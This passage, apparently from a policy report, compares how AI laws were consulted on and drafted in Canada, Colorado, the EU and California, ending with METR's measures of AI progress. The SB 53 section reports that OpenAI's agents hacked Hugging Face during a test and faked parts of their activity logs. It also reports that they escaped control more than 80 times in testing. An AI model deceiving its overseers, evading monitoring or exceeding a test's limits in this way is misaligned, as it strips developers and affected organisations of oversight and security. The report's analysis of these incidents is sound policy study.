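Defenders of this order can argue that a concrete text draws sharper comments than a consultation paper, and the Canadian hearings support them. The Conservative MP Rick Perkins went through the privacy part subsection by subsection and picked out a clause that, on his reading, let companies use personal data in ways that harmed the person concerned. He could hardly have found such a clause in a paper about principles. Champagne also wrote that the most consistent request he had received was for more clarity in the bill, which people could ask for only once they had a text to read.

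Colorado's rules for the new law are a better example, because the attorney general could still rewrite them. The attorney general's office published draft rules on 11 August 2026 and asked for comments on specific choices, such as whether to set a low or a high threshold for when a system "materially influences" a decision. It published a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) acknowledged that the new draft contained "a number of constructive revisions" in response to the first round of comments, but objected to particular rules and asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final version. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules. This exchange took less than three months. When the attorney general held a hearing on 26 October,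 however, the rules were still not final, and companies had about nine weeks left before the law took effect.

The argument for a concrete text is good, but it supports publishing a draft more than introducing a bill, because a draft is just as concrete and easier to change. Opposition MPs in Canada used the same argument against Champagne when he offered them a description of his amendments. One MP said in October 2023 that witnesses could only testify about "what's available to them in the legal text" (openparliament.ca). If Champagne had published AIDA as a draft in June 2022, he could have held the same 314 meetings and introduced a bill that already included the results.

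## The EU AI Act: long consultation, then a major addition for general-purpose models

Unlike Canada and Colorado, which did most of their consulting after they had a bill, the European Union consulted at length first, and it still rewrote much of its proposal. It spent nearly three years on expert advice and public consultation before proposing its AI Act in April 2021, and legislators took almost as long to agree on a text. The proposal had not mentioned general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and rules for them were the legislators' most important addition.

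EU laws start with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, each settle on their own version. Their negotiators then agree a common text in private meetings called trilogues. The Commission's proposal is the nearest equivalent to a bill's introduction at Westminster, because every later change is an amendment to a published text.

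### From an expert group to a proposal

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to advise it on AI. They published draft ethics guidelines, received more than 500 comments and issued a final version in April 2019. Over 350 organisations then tried out a checklist based on the guidelines.

The European Commission published a white paper on 19 February 2020 and took comments until 14 June. It received 1,215 contributions, according to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied the later proposal.

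| Respondents | Contributions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 406 | 33% |
| Companies and business associations | 352 | 29% |
| Campaign groups, consumer bodies and trade unions | 160 | 13% |
| Universities and research institutes | 152 | 13% |
| Public authorities | 73 | 6% |
| Others | 72 | 6% |

AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020) gives a total of over 1,250. That figure includes position papers from people who didn't fill in the questionnaire, which probably explains the difference.

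Most respondents supported regulation and preferred risk-based rules to uniform rules for all AI systems. The white paper had suggested that a use of AI should normally count as high-risk only if both the sector and the particular use were risky. By April 2021 the Commission had replaced this test with a list of high-risk uses and added bans and some lighter duties. The preparation produced a fairly detailed design, most of which is still in the Act.

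But the timing was unlucky, because OpenAI began offering its language model GPT-3 to selected customers on 11 June 2020, three days before the consultation closed. Respondents could hardly have told the Commission what such models would mean for the law. The Commission could have asked about them during the ten months before it published the proposal.

### Sorting AI by what it is for

The Commission divided AI systems into four levels of risk, which still appear on its overview page, *AI Act*. The law would ban a few practices, such as social scoring. It would allow high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, if the system met requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Chatbots would have to tell people they were talking to a machine, and most other systems would face no new duties.

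The European Parliament's official summary of the proposal described a "single future-proof definition of AI", and the definition covered models like GPT-3. The problem was that the Commission sorted systems mainly by their *intended purpose*, meaning the use that the provider specified in its instructions and marketing. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, since the same model can write a birthday poem, summarise a contract or rank job applicants.

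If a small company had built a recruitment tool on a large developer's model, it would have had to show that the tool's training data was suitable and that the tool did not discriminate, because recruitment is a high-risk use. But only the developer, which had trained the model, could see the data, and it would have had no duties because it had never said the model was for recruitment. The Joint Committee on Human Rights made a similar complaint about British law in 2026.

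Few people noticed this gap in 2021. According to *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing on the proposal for members of the European Parliament, stakeholders wanted a different definition of AI, more bans, stronger enforcement and better democratic oversight. One exception was the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with the dangers of AI. Because it had a written proposal to respond to, it was able to point out the gap on general-purpose systems in its comments that August.

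### How general-purpose models got into the law

Governments in the Council began with the opposite idea. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations, suggested a clause under which putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring it under the law. Whoever gave the system a high-risk purpose would carry the duties, so the recruitment company would have been no better off. Governments were also short of time, and Slovakia complained in comments circulated in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the deadline was too short for it to suggest any wording.

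Governments had changed their minds by 6 December 2022, when the Council adopted its position. They now wanted some high-risk requirements to apply to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. The Commission would decide how to apply them after holding a consultation and assessing the costs and benefits. A developer could avoid the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith.

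OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, too late to have changed the Council's mind. It had much more influence on the Parliament, which was still working on its position.

On 14 June 2023 the Parliament adopted 771 amendments, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. They would have placed duties directly on developers of *foundation models*, meaning models that are trained on broad data and that other companies can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test their models and register them with the EU. Developers of models that generated text or images would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. These duties would no longer have depended on a model's intended use.

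The trilogues nearly failed over foundation models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on them and proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies trying to compete with the American developers. Negotiators also had to finish before the Parliament broke up for elections in June 2024. After three days of talks they reached a deal on 8 December 2023, with modest duties for providers of every general-purpose model and heavier ones for providers of the most capable. Officials settled the exact wording over the following weeks. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

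### Duties above and below the threshold

The duties are easiest to find in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the Act with later changes marked. Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
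- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, cyber attacks and loss of control as examples.

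A developer whose model poses a systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. The developer has to report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Neither Colorado's law nor any of the British Acts described so far places such duties on developers of frontier AI.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. A common rule of thumb puts the total at about six calculations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need

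6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 calculations,

which is below the line. If the developer doubled both the parameters and the tokens, the total would be four times as large, 2.4 × 10^25, and the heavier duties would apply.

A developer knows this number early, often before training ends, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. But the number of calculations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because a better training method can produce the same abilities with far fewer. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate an equally capable model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and lets a developer argue that its model above the threshold does not pose one.

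### Changing the rules without a new law

The Commission can also change the threshold by a *delegated act*, the EU's version of a delegated power. The Act requires it to do this when the number no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because training has become more efficient. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. Either can block the change but not amend it, much as British MPs can reject regulations but not rewrite them.

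There may soon be good reason to use this power. In 2023 GPT-4 was one of very few models thought to be above the 10^25 threshold. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. If the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, it already covers many that are no longer among them. Raising it would free the developers of those models from the heavier duties, but it might also exempt a new model trained very efficiently. The July 2026 law did not change the threshold.

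The Commission can change some things even more easily by issuing guidelines, which do not need the Parliament's consent. EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025) describes guidelines in which the Commission decided that a model generally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 calculations to train it and it can generate language.

#### The code of practice

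Most of the practical detail is in a code of practice. Under the Act, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is to help outside experts and interested groups draw up the code and encourage them to revise it as the technology changes. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants commented on successive versions. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and only 23 days before developers' duties began.

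The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

Under one commitment in the safety chapter, developers decide who inside the company oversees risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who checks that the whole arrangement works. The Act contains nothing so specific. More than a year later, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret this commitment, with a detailed checklist for the part that most needed clarifying. Putting detail in a code rather than a law makes the detail easier to revise, but companies may then need guidance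 on the code as well.

### Were the new rules rushed?

Many people in industry objected to the late addition of rules for general-purpose models. DigitalEurope, a trade association for technology companies, complained after the deal on the Act that a last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models had overturned an approach based on the uses of AI. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned within days of the deal that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

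The critics have a good case on procedure. The Commission had assessed the costs and benefits of its 2021 proposal, but nobody did the same for the rules on general-purpose models before negotiators agreed to them, even though the Council had asked for such an assessment in December 2022. The threshold of 10^25 was in neither the Council's text nor the Parliament's. Negotiators added it during the trilogues in late 2023, so the public never had a chance to comment on it as part of a published proposal.

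The wording also shows signs of haste. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market. Yet one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. It is therefore unclear how far the Act covers a model that a company keeps for its own use. Someone reviewing a draft with frontier AI in mind would probably have raised this question, because many of the most capable models spend months inside a company before release, and some may never be released.

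Defenders can point out that legislators had been discussing general-purpose AI since November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. But the direct duties on developers date only from the first half of 2023, and the threshold from that autumn.

Defenders argue more convincingly that leaving these models out would have been worse. The Act would then mainly have required ChatGPT to tell people it is a machine. British legislators also had a bill in progress when ChatGPT appeared, and they left a gap that they were still trying to close four years later. Defenders can add that the negotiators settled fairly little. They agreed on broad duties, and the nearly 1,000 participants in the code then had most of a year to work out what those duties meant in practice. That was real consultation, but it came after the law had passed and could not change the duties or the threshold.

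The procedure was poor, but the decision to cover general-purpose models still looks right. A short public consultation during the trilogues in the summer of 2023 could have tested the idea of a threshold without delaying the Act past the elections.

### The simplification law

The Commission proposed amending the Act on 19 November 2025, as part of a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The high-risk rules were due to start less than nine months later, but the technical standards for how companies should comply were late, and many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules had not been set up on time.

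The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, so that companies would know when to be ready. They also added a ban, not in the Commission's proposal, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Parliament gave its final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

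| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
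| Ban on sexual deepfakes and abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, nearly everything in the Act applies except the high-risk rules. Developers that put a general-purpose model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

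The new law changes some duties as well as dates. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support this. The law also narrows the definition of a safety component, so fewer products count as high-risk, and moves machinery to its own safety legislation. When a company builds a product on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the law now has the AI Office supervise the product as well as the model in most cases, and lets it inspect the company's premises.

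The main change for developers of general-purpose models is that the Commission can no longer formally approve the code and give it general validity across the EU. It must instead publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendments did not suspend or postpone these developers' duties.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time. If that is right, the problem is in the part of the Act that had the longest consultation.

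### Why the older rules slipped first

The high-risk rules followed an expert group, a white paper and a consultation that drew more than 1,200 responses, but companies still don't have to comply with them. Negotiators added the general-purpose rules late and wrote them in a hurry, but those rules took effect on time and so have done better on durability so far.

The high-risk rules were fragile because of how much they cover and depend on, not because of the consultation. They apply to companies in dozens of industries. They also depend on 27 member states setting up authorities, and on standards bodies agreeing on what, for example, adequate accuracy means for each kind of system. The general-purpose rules apply to far fewer companies and have a single enforcer in Brussels. The code gave them the kind of detail that high-risk systems were supposed to get from the missing standards. The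 general-purpose rules would have had the same advantages if the Commission had proposed them in 2021 after a full consultation.

The general-purpose rules survived despite opposition from industry. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both sets of rules. The Commission let the general-purpose duties begin a month later and eventually postponed only the other set.

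It is less clear how much the early consultation helped the rules on frontier AI. The chapter on general-purpose models could almost have been a separate law, since it has its own duties, enforcer and fines, and borrows little from the system of intended uses that respondents had discussed. The earlier work helped mainly because, when ChatGPT arrived, a bill was already under way and legislators had been studying AI for more than a year.

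#### Four months of enforcement

The rules for general-purpose models have not yet been seriously tested. For their first year, the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models, order changes and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

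Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what they changed afterwards.

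Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also summarises an open letter from three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Whether a model is found to meet the threshold depends on such a claim. If a developer reported 9 × 10^24 calculations for a model that actually used 2 × 10^25, the Commission might not find out unless an employee reported it through the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

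## California's SB 1047 and SB 53: a vetoed bill, an expert report and a second attempt

California needed two attempts to pass a law on frontier AI. Like the EU, it uses computing power to decide which AI models its law covers. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom then asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier AI. They reported in June 2025, and he signed a second bill by Wiener, SB 53, that September.

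SB 1047 and SB 53 are the nearest thing we have to a controlled comparison, because the state, lead author, governor and subject were the same both times. The comparison is not very clean, partly because Wiener introduced SB 53 before the experts had published anything.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the later bill, summarises what developers would have had to do:

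- before training, adopt a safety protocol, secure the model against cyber attacks and be able to shut the whole system down
- before release, assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and take reasonable steps to prevent it
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm
- hire an outside auditor to check their compliance

*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, adds that the audits would have been annual and that developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models could have changed which models the law covered.

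The attorney general could have sought a penalty from a developer that broke the law if its model caused death, injury or damage, or an imminent danger to the public. The maximum would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, that would have been $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a repeat.

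### Seven months of amendments

Wiener had published an outline in September 2023 and invited comments, but most of the argument came after he introduced the full bill. The first version exempted a developer from most duties if it made a "positive safety determination". Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* defines this as a reasonable belief that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Developers would have had to decide this before training, when they could only guess what the model would be able to do. The final bill dropped this exemption and required every developer of a covered model to assess it before release.

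Open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to download, objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. He also shifted responsibility for a modified model to whoever modified it, if they spent more than $10 million on the work.

Anthropic objected to a new regulatory agency and to penalties for companies that had not yet harmed anyone. In August Wiener removed the agency but kept the board, and he restricted penalties mostly to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. He also removed criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

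Amending the bill after introduction fixed some faults and won over one large developer. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed the next day by 30 to 9. Eight Californian members of Congress urged Newsom to veto it. They called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. A California governor can only approve or reject a finished bill, whereas a British minister who dislikes part of a bill can table an amendment. Amending after introduction is therefore riskier in California, because the governor may not have taken part in the amending.

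#### The reasons for the veto

Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored where people used a model, applying strict standards to a large model doing something basic but none to a small one making critical decisions. Finally, he wanted a law that could adapt and was "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

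### The experts and their report

Newsom announced the expert group when he vetoed SB 1047. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Li had publicly criticised the bill a few weeks earlier.

The Joint California Policy Working Group published a draft report on 18 March 2025 and took comments for about three weeks. Respondents answered five questions on an online form, according to the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. The draft contained principles and case studies but no legislative clauses, so this was a policy consultation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final version, appeared on 17 June.

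SB 53 follows several of its recommendations.

Bommasani and colleagues argued that developers know most about the risks of their own models, and compared the danger of secrecy to the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew about smoking. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to comply with it, but doesn't set a standard that the framework must meet. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

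The experts wanted compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if it threatens lives. The public can report incidents too. The experts also warned that a capable system might deceive its developer before release, and SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

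The experts advised against relying on a single threshold, and SB 53 uses two. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and puts the heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that trained such a model but earned $200 million a year would have to report incidents and publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses, but would not need a safety framework.

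*Whistleblower protection.* The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. The experts also supported this protection, but it didn't originate with them, because it was already in SB 1047 and the first full version of SB 53.

#### A bill that started before the report

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, ten weeks before the draft report, and the Senate passed it on 28 May, almost three weeks before the final report (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence models*). At that point the bill contained little more than protection for whistleblowers and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate's vote of 37 to 0 therefore does not measure support for the safety rules, which Wiener added by amendment in July, once he had the experts' recommendations.

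More amendments followed on 5 September, and the Assembly committee's analysis says legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Among other changes, they:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm
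- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
- removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered

Some of these cuts went against the expert advice. The report had discussed independent evaluation as well as transparency, and advised policymakers to make sure they could update or replace thresholds. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology recommends new definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

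The Assembly passed the bill a week after these amendments. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on the new text. Although the bill followed an expert inquiry, its last amendments were rushed through, much like the late additions to the British bills.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Penalties and damages if a breach led to harm or imminent danger | Penalties for breaking the disclosure rules or the developer's own framework |
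| Duties before release | Assess the model, add safeguards, hold it back if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a framework and a report on the model |
| Audits | Every year, by an outside auditor | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | $1 million |
| Main opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta, eight members of Congress | Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress; three other business groups unless amended |

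### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came within weeks. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated a "high" cyber security risk under its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required extra safeguards for such a model and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted its framework was "ambiguous" on the point. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

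The dispute exposed a weakness in SB 53. The law binds a company to a framework the company writes itself, so no legislator has seen the wording that matters most. The company can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Consulting longer on the bill would not have made OpenAI's framework clearer.

#### The attack that nobody had to report

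The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July was a harder test because it resembled what supporters of both bills had warned about. Yet Mission Local reported that on 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

Most of the definition supports the official's reading. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. But another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, except in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs during a test of hacking skills, not honesty. The deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the office may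 have decided that it did not, though lawyers could reasonably disagree.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He has a good case, since the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way that clearly raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. It is less clear whether the bill would have prevented the attack. An auditor might have noticed that the test environment was insecure, or might have checked the paperwork and missed it.

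On 21 August, ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. In September OpenAI also backed four other California AI bills, including one on independent safety assessments, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

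California does not appear to have amended SB 53 since signing it, and Congress has not overridden it. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

#### California's case against OpenAI

Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant to the case, because California's unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws.

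Oddly, SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, is not central to its main case about frontier AI. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and ignoring its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. He also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages, although it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If SB 53 had required companies to report such incidents even when they caused no injury, the state would have had much of this information without a subpoena.

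### Did the report make the difference?

Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 make it hard to conclude that the bill failed because it was amended in a hurry and that SB 53 became law because it was based on expert advice. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and is narrower in one respect, because it reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. Its requirements depend no more on where people use a model. He had also asked for adaptability, but legislators removed the attorney general's power to adapt SB 53 before he signed it. If he had meant these objections as conditions, he should have vetoed SB 53 too.

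SB 53 required less of companies than SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists the main complaints about SB 1047 as its liability for harm, shutdown requirement and checks on cloud customers, and SB 53 has none of these. The Decoder's *California passes first sweeping AI safety law* points out that many of the new requirements were already standard practice at large AI companies. Industry's position shifted only partly. Anthropic supported SB 53 outright, but Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that OpenAI still wanted an exemption for companies that followed looser federal or international rules.

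According to CPO Magazine, Wiener attributed the success of SB 53 to working more closely with AI companies and Newsom's office than he had on SB 1047, and to basing his revisions on the expert report. Although he was in the best position to know, he did not say how much each contributed.

The report probably helped Wiener politically, because Newsom had commissioned it and would have found it awkward to veto a bill that set out to follow its advice. Consulting first can therefore make a law more likely to pass without making it better written, at least when the person who can block the law does the consulting.

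New York allows a rough comparison, because its legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025 without commissioning its own expert report. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state laws, predicted that Newsom's signing of SB 53 would make it politically easier for Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the New York bill. She signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. So a state could get much the same law without a working group, although New York's legislators could read California's draft report and Hochul could copy from California's law.

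#### A weaker law that passed

Some critics deny that SB 53 was an improvement. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, argues that lobbying by the technology industry weakened it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires companies to adopt a voluntary safety plan of their choice and be honest about it. On this view, Newsom's signature shows only that Wiener had removed whatever the companies would not accept. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have put state AI policy about two years ahead.

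MultiState calls SB 53 a small step that gives policymakers a foundation to build on. This view has some merit. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law only because SB 53 had made the company's promises binding. SB 1047 could not have had this effect once it was vetoed, however good its clauses were.

But comparing SB 53 with a vetoed bill is too generous a test of its quality. It should be judged by whether it does what it was meant to do, and the first large loss-of-control incident after it took effect fell outside its reporting rules, at least as the state read them. The amendments of September 2025 may have contributed, since they limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm. If so, the gap came partly from late bargaining with opponents, which the expert report did not prevent.

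Newsom's office answers that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. But the law requires recommendations only on which models and developers to cover, so legislators will have to take up the definition of an incident themselves.

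## How long each route takes while AI advances

California's rules on frontier AI went from a draft expert report to duties in force in less than ten months. Britain's law on self-driving vehicles will take about nine years if ministers keep to their timetable. The other laws do not follow this pattern, so the contrast is a weaker argument against long consultation than it looks.

The table gives the length of each stage in months. "Text" means the first published legal wording, which for the Online Safety Act was the draft bill. A dash means there was little or no public consultation on the subject before the text appeared.

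| Law | First consultation to text | Text to enactment | Enactment to main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicles Act | 60 | 6 | About 42, planned |
| Online Safety Act | 25 | 29 | 17 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 14 | 39 | 40, planned |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | – | 14 | 12 |
| California's SB 1047 | 5 | 7, then vetoed | None |
| California's SB 53 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Canada's AIDA | – | 31, then died | None |
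| Colorado's AI law | – | 1 | 31, under a replacement law |
| UK power over AI chatbots | – | 2 | None yet after 7 |

The count for the EU's general-purpose rules starts in June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted its version. The text of SB 53 dates from July 2025, when Wiener added the safety rules.

Colorado's legislature and the UK Parliament, in its vote on chatbots, acted fastest once they had a text. Yet by early December 2026, companies had no new duties under either law. Skipping consultation saved time at the start but did not reliably bring duties into force sooner.

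### Time spent consulting and time spent waiting

Consultation delays a law only if Parliament could have taken the bill sooner. If a department finishes a bill in January but has no place in the government's programme until the autumn, a committee can spend six months on the draft without delaying the law. Published dates rarely show whether Parliament could have taken a bill sooner, so working out how much of the delay came from consultation involves some guesswork.

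The Law Commissions' consultation for the Automated Vehicles Act took 38 months from first paper to final report. Ministers then took seven months to reply and another 15 to introduce a bill, so more than a third of the wait for a bill came after the Commissions had finished.

The Online Safety Bill spent ten months in draft, including two before Parliament appointed a joint committee to examine it. After introduction, it took another 19 months to become law, and politics had more to do with the length of that stage.

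A government can lose more than two years even if it doesn't consult anyone first, as Canada did with AIDA and Britain did with its promised AI bill. The European Commission took comments on its white paper for only four months, and the later delay to the high-risk rules had administrative causes.

Colorado is harder to classify, because some of its two-year argument might have taken place before enactment if consultation had started earlier. At Westminster, too, time saved before a bill's introduction may be needed later for amendments. Officials told Sargeant and Pannell that ministers had come to expect bills faster, which left less time to check the text before introduction and made corrective amendments more likely.

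### How fast the models improve

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR gives each model a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and has timed skilled people on most of them. It uses the model's results to estimate how the chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

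In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019. The estimated doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

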